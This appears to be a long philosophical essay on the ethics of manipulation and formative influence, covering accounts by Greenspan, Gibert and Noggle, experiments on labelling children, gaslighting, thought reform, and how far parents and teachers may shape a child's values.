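Greenspan starts from the target's complaint. She argues that a manipulator sets up unfair terms of social exchange, and she compares this to price-fixing. The manipulator takes more than his share of power over the target's choice and usually betrays the target's trust as well.

One of Greenspan's examples is a boss who describes every tedious task as an alternative to something worse he might have assigned. In a version a student reported to her, the employees also had to talk as if they had volunteered. They may know exactly what is going on, but they can't easily object, because they are supposed to treat the boss as a benefactor. In another case, a department asks a professor known for her high standards to chair a colleague's tenure committee, because the others don't want to be seen criticising the candidate. The professor understands the plan and shares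 their low opinion of the candidate, but she still resents being their puppet. Nobody has tricked her or made her reason badly, so this case favours Greenspan's view over Renzo's and Noggle's.

Her account can also explain why some manipulation seems innocent. We expect teachers to make a subject exciting, even if that means passing over its problems at first, and we expect friends to cheer us up. An employee whose boss ignores good ideas from subordinates may let the boss think an idea was his own. Greenspan says this kind of manipulation compensates for terms that were already unfair. If Tonya is tempted to return to an abusive partner, friendship probably gives Irving some licence to stop her, but it would not permit lying to her for months.

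It is hard to say what the terms of a relationship are. In some families everyone uses guilt trips and expects them, but a daughter who grew up in one can still object. Greenspan could sensibly reply that the terms depend on what people may reasonably expect, not on what they are used to. But then we need some idea of fair treatment before we can tell which expectations are reasonable.

### Is there a separate wrong at all?

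In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) rejects the view that manipulation is wrong because it impairs or bypasses a person's reasoning. She argues that it is wrong only when it infringes some other right against interference, a position she calls the Reductive View.

She supports it with cases in which someone worsens another person's reasoning without, in her view, doing anything wrong:

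- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties will seem cheap.
- A lawyer picks an expert witness partly for his charm.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, and he starts taking foolish risks.

Gibert thinks it would be wrong to bring up a man's painful secret to make him too ashamed to negotiate well, because doing so would violate one of his rights, such as his right to privacy.

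Parmer doubts that her cases are so innocent. Lawyers dispute how far they may go for a client, and sports officials penalise some kinds of gamesmanship. Even if these tactics are permissible, this may be because conventions exempt them, just as the rules of boxing permit a knockout without making it acceptable to knock people out elsewhere. People who join in give up their claim against being manipulated, but keep their claim to privacy. This explanation works well for basketball but less well for the customer buying a tie, who may not know that he has joined an activity where manipulation is allowed.

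Gibert also considers Molly and Sue, friends who are both interested in Tom. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested in him. Gibert says that Molly violates his right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have. If Gibert can add a right against misleading people whenever she needs one, it is not clear why she can't add a right against manipulating them.

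Irving's sulking is another problem for Gibert. Tonya has no obvious right to his good temper, so Gibert must either find some other right that he infringes or accept that he does nothing wrong by sulking until Tonya turns down the job. Gibert's view is still useful, because when someone complains of manipulation, it often helps to ask what else was wrong. The answer may be a lie or a breach of confidence, which is easier to judge.

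### Manipulation that eases social life

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He thinks it seems bad because we have the most extreme examples in mind. He first argues that it isn't pro tanto wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He then argues that it isn't pro tanto bad either, because it helps people cooperate when reasoning would fail or make things worse, and they could hardly live well together without it.

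The first argument is incomplete, because every case of manipulation might have some wrong-making feature even if no single feature is present in all of them. Cohen needs a case with no wrong-making feature, and his examples of tact may supply one. Suppose a host notices that a guest is too shy to speak and asks her to help in the kitchen, where she soon relaxes. If this is manipulation, the host seems to have nothing to regret.

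The second argument is weaker, because something can be indispensable and still bad in itself. Surgery requires cutting people open, but each cut is still an injury. Bělohrad's view is almost the opposite of Cohen's. *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* holds that manipulation is prima facie immoral because it always involves deception about the manipulator's intentions, and tries to explain away the supposedly innocent cases.

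Part of this disagreement is about the word. In ordinary speech, nobody would accuse the host of manipulating his guest.

### When the influence changes someone's values

So far Irving has wanted to change one decision at a time. Suppose instead that he spends two years teasing Tonya about her ambition and being especially warm when she puts her friends before her work. She gradually comes to care less about her career. When she is offered a job in another city, she cheerfully turns it down without needing any prompting from him.

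It is difficult to say whether Irving has harmed her, because she has lost something by her old values and perhaps gained something by her new ones. Noggle's explanation has a similar problem, because her refusal is not a mistake by the standards she now holds. Noggle could look for earlier mistakes, such as moments when Irving made her more ashamed of her ambition than he thought she should be. But Noggle's 1996 test uses the influencer's own standards, so even these would not count as mistakes if Irving sincerely thinks ambition is contemptible.

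Buss's point that manipulated people still choose is true of every decision Tonya makes after the two years, but this suggests that autonomy requires more than choosing. One could ask whether an autonomous person would have rejected Irving's influence, but Tonya might have answered yes before it began and no afterwards. It also doesn't help much to argue that manipulation can reduce autonomy for a while but increase it overall, since Tonya may disagree with her earlier self about which life is more her own.

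Renzo's explanation fits the case better, because Irving has arranged for Tonya's judgement to serve his ends even in decisions he doesn't know about. But a piano teacher also hopes that her pupils will love music and make later choices accordingly. To condemn Irving and not the teacher, Renzo would have to show that Irving interfered with Tonya's response to reasons, while the teacher gave her pupils new reasons.

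Gibert would need a right that protects people's values. Some philosophers defend a right to mental integrity, but a right against every uninvited change in someone's values would forbid most friendships. Cohen would probably add that encouragement and tact also shape people over the years, usually without wronging them.

Baron and Greenspan can criticise Irving without deciding which of Tonya's values are better. Baron could say that he wanted too much control over what sort of person his friend became. Greenspan could say that friends expect to change each other somewhat, but Tonya never agreed to a campaign. Greenspan also discusses, with reservations, Annette Baier's test of whether trust would survive if the person who trusts knew what the other was relying on. Tonya might well forgive Irving if she found out, but her forgiveness would prove less than forgiveness usually does, because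 he helped to form the values behind it.

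## How can speech build up or undermine a person's sense of self?

When Irving teased Tonya about her ambition for two years, he was also telling her what sort of person she was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a quicker version of this tactic, "negging", in which Irving makes Tonya feel bad about herself and then presents the choice he doesn't want as confirming that feeling. But nobody acquires a sense of self without hearing other people's views of their character, so people can't avoid the danger by keeping those views to themselves.

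### Learning to be someone

Descartes's thinker establishes his own existence by reflecting alone. The moral philosopher Annette Baier criticised this picture in *Cartesian persons* (1981). In her view, "Persons essentially are second persons who grow up with other persons." A second person is someone others call "you". *Baier, Annette*, an encyclopedia entry on her work, explains that children become self-conscious by mastering this pronoun, as others address them and they address others in turn.

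A father might ask his two-year-old why she hit her brother. She probably can't tell him, and he may know that. But his question treats her as someone who acts for reasons, and if people keep asking her such questions, she will learn to answer them. She would learn much less if he only carried her into another room.

One might accept this as child psychology and still doubt that persons are "essentially" second persons, since a creature that came into existence with an adult's mind would also seem to be a person. But the psychological claim alone makes speech morally important. If children learn to judge and answer because people address them as able to, then people can also hold them back by addressing them as unable to.

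In *Holding and letting go* (2014), Hilde Lindemann argues that the stories people tell about one another make up a person's identity. We "hold" someone in her identity, she thinks, when we treat her according to the stories we use to make sense of her. A family that thinks of a boy as the careful one may let him carry the baby, which gives him practice at being careful. He would not get that practice if they thought of him as the clumsy one. Holding someone badly can lower her self-respect and limit her part in social life. Even a story that was once accurate can do this, as when parents go on treating a man of thirty as the reckless teenager he used to be. Lindemann therefore thinks that holding someone well includes letting go of stories that no longer fit.

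People can lead someone to act in line with their beliefs about her without ever telling her what they believe. *Eighty phenomena about the self*, a review of psychological research, describes an experiment in which men talked to women over an intercom. When a man believed the woman was physically attractive, she behaved more appealingly, presumably because he was warmer towards her.

Charles Taylor is interested in the words people use to understand themselves. In *Self-interpreting animals* (1985), he argues that how someone understands her feelings partly determines what those feelings are. A man who is ashamed of his accent sees it as something that lowers him. If he comes to believe nothing is wrong with it, he may still feel a twinge when he speaks in public, but that feeling is no longer quite shame.

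New words can change feelings. In the 1970s, American feminists began to speak of "sexual harassment". Before that, a woman whose boss kept touching her might have thought she was too sensitive. The phrase described something he had done wrong, and her embarrassment could turn into anger.

It is hard to say whether the phrase revealed an anger she already had or produced it. Taylor would say it did both. Prospect's *How words shape our world* quotes his remark that "discovery and invention are two sides of the same coin." On this view, a new description can change what it describes and still be wrong. If Irving tells Tonya that her ambition is really a fear of being close to people, she may start to feel uneasy whenever she works late and take this as proof that he was right.

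### Experiments with labels

Psychologists have tested how telling people what they are like affects their behavior. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to teach fifth graders (about ten years old) not to drop litter and to clean up after others. They repeatedly told the children in one group that they were neat and tidy, and those in another that they should be. A third group heard neither message. The children who were told they were tidy improved considerably more than the others. A Macmillan textbook notes that the researchers tested the children again several weeks after the first tests.

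In a second experiment, the researchers told second graders either that they were good at maths or that they were motivated to do well in it. Both messages worked better than telling children they ought to do well or saying nothing. But children who received rewards for solving problems also did well, so a teacher may get similar results without saying anything about a child's character.

Miller and colleagues suggest two reasons why persuasion did worse. Telling a child that she should be tidy implies that she isn't, whereas telling her that she is tidy "disguises persuasive intent". The difference matters morally, because the label may have worked either because it didn't insult the children or because they didn't see what the adults were doing. The experiments can't separate these explanations, since the label was both kinder than the persuasion and less obviously an attempt to change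 anyone.

Later experiments changed only a word or two. Bryan, Master and Walton (2014), in *"Helping" Versus "Being a Helper"*, studied 149 children aged three to six. An adult talked to some of them about children who choose "to help", talked to others about children who choose "to be helpers", and didn't mention helping to a third group. While the children played with toys, they had four chances to stop and help, for example by picking up spilled crayons. Those who had heard about "helpers" helped significantly more than both other groups, and a second experiment found the same with a new adult. According to UC San Diego's *Want a Young Child to "Help" or "Be a Helper"?*, talking about "helping" had no more effect than not mentioning it. The researchers think that the noun suggests a kind of person and that children want to be a good kind.

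Asking children to "be helpers" rather than "to help" can discourage them when things go wrong. In *Asking Children to "Be Helpers" Can Backfire After Setbacks*, Foster-Hanson, Cimpian and colleagues (2020) reported two studies with a total of 139 four- and five-year-olds. In the first, the children acted out scenes such as pouring milk and spilling it. After the failures, children asked to "be helpers" had more negative attitudes than those asked "to help".

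The second study, of 75 children, used real failures. As Young (2018) explains in *Growth mindset doesn't only apply to learning*, when a child picked up a box to put it away, the bottom gave way and ping-pong balls fell all over the floor. Afterwards the "helpers" were less likely than the other children to take on two tasks that needed effort, but more likely to do the easy task of picking up some crayons. Young suggests that picking up the crayons was a safe way for them to feel like helpers again. Among the children who avoided both harder tasks, the "helpers" also rated their own helping abilities lower.

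The adults in this study reacted to the accidents without emotion. A parent would probably have told the child that the box was broken, which might have prevented the effect. The study therefore shows what may happen when a child fails to be what an adult has called her and nobody explains why.

The evidence from adults is mixed. In 2011 Bryan and three co-authors reported that more people voted after answering questions about being "a voter" instead of about "voting". FORRT's *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat this result. Three of the original authors had argued that the wording would work only where being a voter mattered enough to people. In *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (2020), Gerber, Huber and Fang designed a replication to meet that objection and found no effect even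 in competitive states. As Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien warn in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (2019), researchers can easily produce a false failure through their choices of design and analysis. But similar choices can also produce a false success, and the original experiments were small.

A related result about cheating has held up better. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, asked 768 Japanese adults to toss a coin ten times at home and paid them for each head they reported. The instructions included "don't cheat" for some, "don't be a cheater" for others, and no mention of cheating for the rest. "Don't be a cheater" reduced cheating more than "don't cheat" did. An earlier study of 99 people had found the same, with a fairly large difference of 0.71 standard deviations between the two warnings. Guo and colleagues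 suspected that its small sample had exaggerated the effect, so they recruited enough people to detect one half as large.

Labels can also have the opposite effect to what their wording suggests. Agogué and Parguel (2020), in *Nudging individuals' creativity using social labeling*, gave 200 adults a questionnaire about their creativity and then told most of them, at random, that they had scored as creative, moderately creative or not creative. Everyone then had to think of ways to drop an egg ten metres without breaking it. On a measure of originality, people labelled "creative" averaged 5.81 and people labelled "not creative" averaged 5.63, both higher than the 5.05 average of those given no label. Agogué and Parguel argue, from two further experiments, that the good label gave people confidence and the bad one made them try harder. They also cite research by Nicolas Guéguen, who found that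 people tend to defy a bad label if the next task lets them disprove it, and otherwise tend to act in line with it.

These studies measured behaviour soon after the label, or at most some weeks later, and people can change their behaviour without changing their sense of self. According to *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, children cheat less in a guessing game if someone has told them that they have a good reputation, even when nobody is watching. The fifth graders may likewise have been living up to their teacher's opinion without changing their opinion of themselves.

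### Persuasion, lie or manipulation?

Suppose a teacher tells an untidy class that they are tidy, and a month later they are. Her statement has become true because the children believed it. It is not obvious whether she has persuaded them, lied to them or manipulated them.

The case for persuasion is that other people often notice things about us that we miss. If a teacher has seen several children pick up paper without being asked and tells the class so, she is giving them evidence about themselves, which they can assess and reject. A hopeful remark can also have good grounds. A swimming coach may know that a nervous pupil can cross the pool only if she believes she can. When he tells her that she will manage it, he expects to be right, partly because he has said so. He could explain this openly without spoiling the effect, since "you'll do it if you trust yourself" is both true and encouraging.

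If the teacher thinks on Monday that the class is filthy, there is a good case for calling her statement a lie, whatever happens by the end of the month. She might reply that such remarks are not reports. A dentist who tells a frightened child that she is brave is mostly encouraging her. But a seven-year-old whose teacher says that she is good at maths will probably take it as information. By contrast, Bryan and colleagues did not lie when they talked about children who choose to be helpers, because they made no claim about the child in front of them.

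The case for calling a label manipulative is strongest when the label works only if its purpose is hidden. Agogué and Parguel say that adults reject a label if they notice that it is meant to persuade them. The researchers also gave participants made-up scores, though they told them the truth afterwards. On the hidden-influence view, that is manipulation. It is also manipulation under Noggle's 1996 definition whenever the speaker thinks the label is false, but a teacher who sincerely overrates her class would not be manipulating them under that definition.

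But hiding the purpose may not always be necessary. A mother could tell her son that she calls him a helper because she would like him to be one and thinks he would like it too. If he then helps more gladly, she does not seem to have manipulated him.

Whether praise is persuasion or manipulation depends on what the speaker believes and whether she could explain why she is saying it. A teacher who has noticed real signs of tidiness in her pupils and tells them they are tidy is persuading them. If she thinks they are hopeless and relies on their not guessing why she praises them, she is both lying to them and manipulating them. That is still true if the pupils later become tidy, though they may then have less to complain about.

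A false label also leaves a child badly prepared for failure. If the teacher has said "you are tidy people", one messy afternoon may seem to prove her wrong, whereas praise for what the children did, such as "you've kept the room tidy this week", would still be true.

### Becoming someone else as an adult

Adults sometimes want other people to help them change what they care about. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, although symphonies still bore her. She has some idea that symphonies are good, which gives her a reason to take the class, but she needs the class because she doesn't yet understand what is good about them.

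Callard calls such a person an aspirant, someone who acts for the sake of a value she does not yet fully grasp. She answers the puzzle by saying that the aspirant has "proleptic", or anticipatory, reasons, which partly fit the person she is now. The aspirant might stay awake through a symphony because she wants a good grade or has promised herself some chocolate. But she knows these are not the best reasons for listening, and she hopes to replace them. Callard contrasts her with an ambitious person, who already thinks he understands the value of what he is pursuing.

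A music teacher is in an unusual position because she can't simply give a student the real reasons for loving a symphony, which the student can't yet fully assess. She can instead ask the student to listen for the moment when the oboe takes over the tune, or remind her of the exam. Either way, she gets the student to act for a reason other than the one the teacher thinks most important. This would count as manipulation under one of Gorin's conditions.

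That verdict seems wrong. The student asked for help and knows the exam is a substitute for a better reason, so the teacher has nothing to hide. Irving's campaign to make Tonya less ambitious was different because she hadn't asked to change and didn't know he was trying to change her. Gorin's condition probably needs an exception for people who know a reason is only a substitute and want to outgrow it.

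A mentor can still mislead an aspirant. If the teacher talks about nothing but the exam, the student may get her grade and stop listening to music. False praise is also more dangerous here than in the swimming lesson, because the swimmer will soon find out whether she can cross the pool, while the music student relies on her teacher to tell her whether she is hearing more than she did last month. If the teacher calls her a real musician after three weeks, she loses one of her few ways to measure her progress.

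It also matters whether the aspirant can decide that she was wrong. A recruit to a cult may be an aspirant too, since she is trying to grasp a value that others say they already understand. They may tell her that everyone has doubts at her stage. A piano teacher could say much the same and often be right, but the pupil can give up lessons and say that the music never came to mean anything to her. The recruit may find that her friends treat that conclusion as a failure of faith.

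### Taking away the standing to judge

The word "gaslighting" comes from the film *Gaslight* (1944), in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she is losing her mind. When she sees the gaslights dim, he makes her think she is imagining it. Kate Abramson argues in an influential 2014 article and in her book *On Gaslighting* (2024) that gaslighting goes beyond planting a false belief. The gaslighter tries, consciously or not, to make his target feel that her reactions, memories and perceptions are so baseless that she is in no position to disagree with him.

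A gaslighter attacks his victim's confidence in her own judgement, which an ordinary liar can leave intact or even depend on. He often does this by telling her that she is paranoid, crazy or too sensitive. He treats her as if she couldn't answer for herself, although she can. The father who asked his two-year-old for her reasons did the opposite, treating her as able to answer before she was.

Guéguen's research on bad labels suggests one reason why they are hard to resist. Someone whose colleague calls her disorganised can disprove it by producing a neat set of accounts. If the colleague calls her hysterical, that is much harder to disprove, because an angry denial seems to confirm it and silence seems like agreement.

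Abramson's words "consciously or not" cover a husband who honestly believes that his wife is irrational whenever she criticises him. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, he would not be manipulating her, just as the teacher who overrates her class would not be manipulating anyone. Abramson's account fits the wife's complaint better, since the husband's sincerity does not protect her confidence. But it also makes the accusation of gaslighting easier to misuse. Even if his memory is wrong, a man who says he remembers an argument differently is not gaslighting his wife but disagreeing with her, and she can disagree in return.

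Sometimes a person's judgement really is unreliable. A psychiatrist may have to tell a patient that his neighbours are not poisoning him and that his illness makes him believe they are. She denies his authority on something that matters a great deal to him. But she can limit her claim to what the illness affects, tell him what evidence would change her mind and, unlike a gaslighter, try to restore his confidence in his own judgement.

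### Words that end the argument

Robert Jay Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) describes an attempt to remake people's identities completely. In the mid-1950s Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people in Hong Kong who had been through "thought reform" in Communist China. Some of the Westerners had spent years in Chinese prisons, including a French doctor whom Lifton calls Dr Vincent. His captors told him that he was not really a doctor but a spy, and that his medical work was a cover.

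Like the fifth graders, Vincent was repeatedly told what he was. But his captors also kept him in chains and deprived him of sleep, and his cellmates denounced him for hours at a time. Under this pressure he confessed to espionage. He and other prisoners learned to redescribe their past from what their captors called the people's standpoint. For example, they described talking about the news with another foreigner as passing on intelligence.

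Lifton thought that language was one of several features of thought reform, along with control over whom people could talk to and pressure to confess. He coined the term "thought-terminating cliché" for short phrases that settle a question before anyone has thought about it. If a student in a thought reform programme wanted to form his own opinion, for example, the group could call this "bourgeois mentality". The label made his wish a fault in him, and any defence of his opinion then looked like further evidence of that fault.

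Lifton's interviews can't show what the vocabulary would have done alone, because these prisoners were also coerced. Its lasting power seems limited, since most of the Westerners gave up their new beliefs after their release, when other people no longer upheld them.

Still, the contrast with Taylor's view is useful. The phrase "sexual harassment" let a woman describe something that had been hard to put into words. She could then ask whether it fitted what her boss had done, and could decide that he had only been clumsy. "Bourgeois mentality" discouraged the student from asking whether it fitted him. But how people use a phrase matters as much as the phrase itself. A psychoanalyst who speaks of "resistance" may be drawing attention to something her patient keeps avoiding, but if she calls it resistance whenever he disagrees with her, she rules out the possibility that he is right.

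### When the person cannot answer, or answers wrongly

One test these cases suggest is whether a person can reject what someone else says about her and have her rejection count. The teacher's pupils can point to the mess on the floor, and the music student can say that she still hears nothing special. The gaslighter's wife and Lifton's prisoners could also object, but their objections only counted against them. *Track Thyself?*, an article on self-tracking technology, similarly argues that people should be able to understand, challenge and correct the labels their devices give them.

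The test doesn't cover everyone. A woman with advanced dementia may no longer remember that she was a teacher. If her children keep talking to her about her pupils, she can't tell them whether the story still fits, yet they seem to be treating her well. On Lindemann's view, they are holding her in an identity she can no longer maintain alone. They should probably stop if the stories begin to distress her, but they have to make that judgement for her.

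The test is also hard to apply when disagreement may really be a symptom. A man's friends tell him that he is an alcoholic, and he says that he isn't. Heavy drinkers often do deny it, so his friends have some reason to discount his denial and would be foolish to give up the first time he objects. But they can point to how much he drank last week and the mornings he missed work, and tell him what would change their minds. If he then stays sober for six months without difficulty and they still call him an alcoholic in denial, it is hard to see what he could do to convince them.

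## What may parents and teachers say to form a child's values?

Like the woman with dementia, a two-year-old can't tell her family that they have got her wrong. She also has hardly any values yet for her parents to respect, a difficulty the woman's children don't face. Rational persuasion is little help at first, because she can't assess a reason unless some things already matter to her. A girl who doesn't care whether her brother is hurt won't treat "that hurts him" as a reason to stop hitting him. Babies seem to be born with likes, dislikes and perhaps some sympathy, but nobody is born caring about honesty or fairness. Her parents can't argue her into her first values, and until she has some, no argument can persuade her.

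Philosophers of education call a version of this problem the paradox of educating for autonomy. In *Educating for Autonomy*, Abdullayeva (2020) traces it to Richard Peters, who wrote that children must enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Training a child in habits bypasses her reasoning, which threatens the competence that autonomy requires. Passing on a tradition gives her other people's values, which threatens her authenticity.

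Peters replied that habits can be intelligent. Someone who takes her shoes off at the door without thinking can still see that this keeps the floor clean, and can make an exception if there is broken glass around. Abdullayeva thinks this answers only the worry about competence. A woman may question the rules of her religion, defend them and adapt them to new situations, and still have inherited the religion from her parents, who inherited it from theirs.

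Teaching children to examine their habits doesn't obviously help, because adults have to instil that habit too. John Stuart Mill's father and Jeremy Bentham trained him to analyse everything from early childhood, and Mill later fell into a depression in which his habit of analysis seemed alien to him. But he recovered, recommitted himself to utilitarianism on grounds he had found in his own experience, and wrote a perceptive account of his upbringing. His education may have helped him judge it.

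### Is all formative influence wrong?

A drastic response is that adults should not try to shape children's values at all. Tillson argues that anyone who says this seems committed to the idea that children, like seeds, have an innate direction of growth, and that adults wrong them by obstructing it. Rousseau held a similar view.

Tillson points out that even a seed may need help if it has fallen on a road. A child's nature also doesn't seem to contain one best adult for the child to become. A sculptor can carve many different statues from the same block of marble, although Michelangelo wrote that the statue already lay inside it. Natural tendencies aren't always good, either. Tillson cites the educationalist Ken Robinson's remark that children have a natural ability to become good pickpockets.

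A milder proposal is that teachers should describe many views of what is true and good without recommending any. Tillson finds this coherent but much too timid, since a science teacher shouldn't present the theory of the four humours as a rival to modern medicine. His objection is weaker for values, because people disagree about which of them have been refuted, but it still holds for some. A teacher would let her class down if she described kindness and bullying without recommending kindness.

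Tillson also considers Sonja Foss and Cindy Griffin's worry that trying to change other people involves a desire to control them. Foss and Griffin propose an "invitational rhetoric", in which a speaker explains how she sees things without trying to convert anyone. Tillson doubts that this differs much from open-minded persuasion. He concludes that we often have good reason to encourage some ways of developing and discourage others.

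That is convincing, but it doesn't settle much. Someone can object to a father making his daughter a Catholic simply because they think the decision belonged to the daughter, without supposing that she was naturally growing into something else. Tillson himself argues in *Children, Religion and the Ethics of Influence* that parents and teachers may not initiate children into religious belief systems. Some of his critics want different grounds for the same ban, while others would allow initiation under certain conditions. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that adults may form children's values, but they disagree about which values and how.

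### When are a child's values her own?

According to Abdullayeva, Robert Noggle argued in 2005 that the paradox assumes a value can be authentic only if it grew out of something already authentic in the person. A child's first values could then be her own only if she had created herself, which is impossible because she would have had to exist beforehand. Noggle instead thinks that a self gradually forms out of a kind of psychological "soup", and that the first stable self is authentic because there was no earlier self for anyone to override. Later changes are authentic too if they come from the person's own efforts to resolve tensions in what she believes and wants. Someone might stop believing in God, for example, because she can't reconcile the belief with the suffering she sees.

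Noggle applies this even to Olivia, whose parents raised her to think that women are naturally subservient. By adulthood, her deepest wish is to be a housewife. Noggle is outraged by what her parents did but denies that they imprisoned some better Olivia. Sally's case is different because her psychologists erased an existing self overnight.

Abdullayeva objects that Olivia may be psychologically unable to resist her wish to be submissive, and that a life spent obeying such a wish is hardly autonomous. The objection seems right. Noggle shows that Olivia's values didn't displace any others, but someone who has only ever had one set of values may still be unable to question them.

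Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers (2008) argue that adults may instil an attitude in a child as long as it doesn't prevent her from being morally responsible for her actions when she grows up. In Cuypers's 2009 version, which Abdullayeva discusses, a person is responsible for an action only if she knows whether it is right or wrong, has enough control over it, and acts from values that are authentically hers. Parents may therefore train a child to tell the truth, since an honest adult can still decide what to do, but they may not make her so afraid of disobeying that she grows up to obey anyone who gives her orders.

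Abdullayeva objects that this makes a moral life the only option for an autonomous person. That may confuse being responsible with being good, since a burglar is responsible for his burglaries. A better objection is that the test is too permissive. Olivia may know right from wrong, control her temper and deserve blame when she is cruel to a neighbour. She could be responsible for nearly everything she does without ever having been able to take another kind of life seriously.

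Kyla Ebels-Duggan argues in *Freedom and Influence in Formative Education* (2018) that a desire or commitment is a person's own if she can exercise first-person authority over it. Roughly, she can settle whether to keep it by thinking about what it concerns. For example, a woman who is asked whether she believes in keeping promises thinks about promises. A man with a phobia of lifts lacks this authority over his fear. He may be sure that the lift is safe and still have to wait and see whether he can get into it.

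Ebels-Duggan thinks a value can be both learned and really the child's own, so she doesn't try to separate the two. She also rejects attempts to do so by looking for innate tendencies. Her test seems to explain what is wrong with Olivia's upbringing better than Noggle's view does, since Olivia would keep her wish even if she concluded that there was no good reason for it.

But some of a person's most important attachments don't depend on her conclusions either. In *Love and Agency* (2019), Ebels-Duggan herself observes that nobody can love at will or reason her way into love. A daughter who decides that her father is selfish may go on loving him. It would be strange to say that her love isn't her own, and stranger to say that her parents wronged her by encouraging it. So the test probably suits opinions and principles better than affections, although parents form all three together.

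### Speech that a child can answer later

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas contrasts speech aimed at reaching agreement with strategic speech, which aims to produce an effect. Someone who wants agreement implies that what she says is true, that it is appropriate for her to say it and that she means it. Her listener can challenge any of these claims, and she is then expected to give reasons. Someone speaking strategically needs only to produce the effect she wants, and may do so openly, by threatening, or secretly, by deceiving.

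A mother who tells her two-year-old that biting is wrong is doing something between persuasion and manipulation. She means what she says and could defend it, but he can't challenge it, and for the moment she mainly wants him to stop biting.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Habermas distinguishes raising a child from choosing her genes, which he objects to. He grants that parents place expectations on a child long before she can question them. But they do so by talking to her, and people who talk can ask each other for reasons. When she is older, she can ask why they had those expectations, reject their answer and free herself from what they taught her. He thinks even neurotic attachments may give way to this kind of reflection. If her parents had instead selected an embryo for musical talent, she could resent the decision but could not revise it in conversation with them.

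One might object that early speech can be as hard to answer as a parent's choice of genes. Most adults remember nothing said to them before they were about three. If a father always spoke of strangers in a frightened voice, his daughter may be nervous with new people at forty without knowing why, and she can't dispute a remark she doesn't remember. The effects of some chosen genes would be easier to escape, since a woman whose parents selected her for musical talent can still become a plumber.

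This objection seriously weakens the idea that upbringing and genetic design differ in kind. Habermas says that a grown child can in principle answer her upbringing, but doing so may take ten years of therapy, or never happen. The contrast is still useful for thinking about how to speak to children. A child who hears "We don't lie, because people need to be able to trust us" can return to that claim years later, when she wonders about a white lie, but a frightened tone gives her nothing to argue with until someone puts the fear into words. Peters thought, on the basis of developmental psychology, that giving young children reasons for rules has very little effect. Even so, parents who give reasons early leave the child something to disagree with later, much as the father who asked his two-year-old why she had hit her brother was preparing her to have an answer.

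### Teaching a child what one believes

Suppose a father takes his daughter to church because he believes that Christianity is true and wants her to believe it too. Most people think he may do this if she will grow up able to make up her own mind. The philosophers Matthew Clayton and Adam Swift disagree. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, calls their position the exclusion view, because on this view parents should exclude the fact that they hold a view from decisions that may influence a child's values. The dispute is about religion, lifestyle and other matters on which reasonable people differ, and nobody involved thinks that parents should be neutral about honesty.

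Clayton objects to parents' motives more than their actions. He thinks a parent may serve meat to give a child a balanced diet, but not to turn the child into a committed meat-eater. He compares children to patients in a coma. A surgeon who thinks an unconscious woman would look better with a different nose should wait until she wakes up and ask her. Parents should likewise leave controversial questions until the child can consent to an answer. In *Independence for Children*, Clayton adds that parents owe a child an upbringing she won't later be alienated from, guided by reasons she can accept whatever religion or ethics she comes to hold.

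Hohl replies that a child is unlike an unconscious patient, who will wake with the values she had before. A child is still forming her values and already asks questions about them. Clayton's standard of later acceptance is also hard to meet. A woman who converts at thirty may regret that nobody taught her to pray, and feel as distant from her neutral upbringing as an atheist feels from a religious one. Clayton could say that even she can accept the reason for her upbringing, which was to leave the choice to her. Many believers would accept that reason, but those who think faith is too important to leave to chance would not.

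Swift reaches a similar conclusion in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion* by asking why parents should have authority over children at all. Swift argues that children need an intimate relationship with particular adults who also have authority over them, and that parents have only the rights this relationship requires. The relationship requires a good deal of openness, and a father who hid his faith from his daughter, or checked every remark for religious influence, would be distant from her. So he may take her to church to show her who he is and what he cares about, just as a mother who loves Beethoven may take her child to a concert. He may even hope that his daughter will come to believe, but he may not take her in order to make her believe. Swift also thinks that the daughter's getting to know her father could hardly justify years of compulsory weekly visits.

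Swift argues that parents who see a son only as one more believer for their church do him a far greater wrong than parents who protect his ability to decide but sometimes, out of love, steer him towards their faith. He says a child could readily forgive the second kind of parent.

In practice, hoping is difficult to separate from aiming. A father who hopes his daughter will believe will probably tell her the stories he finds most moving, and he may not know whether he chose them to reveal something about himself or to win her over. In *Family Values Reconsidered*, a reply to critics of their earlier book, Harry Brighouse and Swift acknowledged that their views about parents' rights to shape children's values were somewhat unclear. Tim Fowler, whom Hohl discusses, raises a different problem for the exclusion view. A child whose parents recommend nothing will still be exposed to other influences,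 and may learn what to want from consumer culture.

Hohl's own view is that parents may try to convince a child of what they believe, but may not try to control what she ends up believing. She lists signs that a parent is keeping to this:

- The parent encourages questions and reflection.
- He tells the truth about his own view and about others.
- He does not punish the child for disagreeing.
- He does not make her display loyalty to his values.
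- He treats other people's values with respect.

Hohl adds that because children depend so heavily on their parents, parents must give other adults a real chance to influence the child, including adults who disagree with them. An atheist mother, for example, should let a Christian neighbour explain his faith to her son, and may then explain why she disagrees.

Hohl thinks these conditions rule out sending a child to a religious school so that she will adopt its faith, and also getting her to pray before dinner until she becomes a Christian without realizing it. But parents also get young children to say "thank you" long before they feel any gratitude, and nobody minds. Hohl can fairly answer that gratitude isn't controversial, but her permission to convince children begins only when they can discuss things. She says children start asking questions at about two or three, and may be asking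 about the nature of God by four or five.

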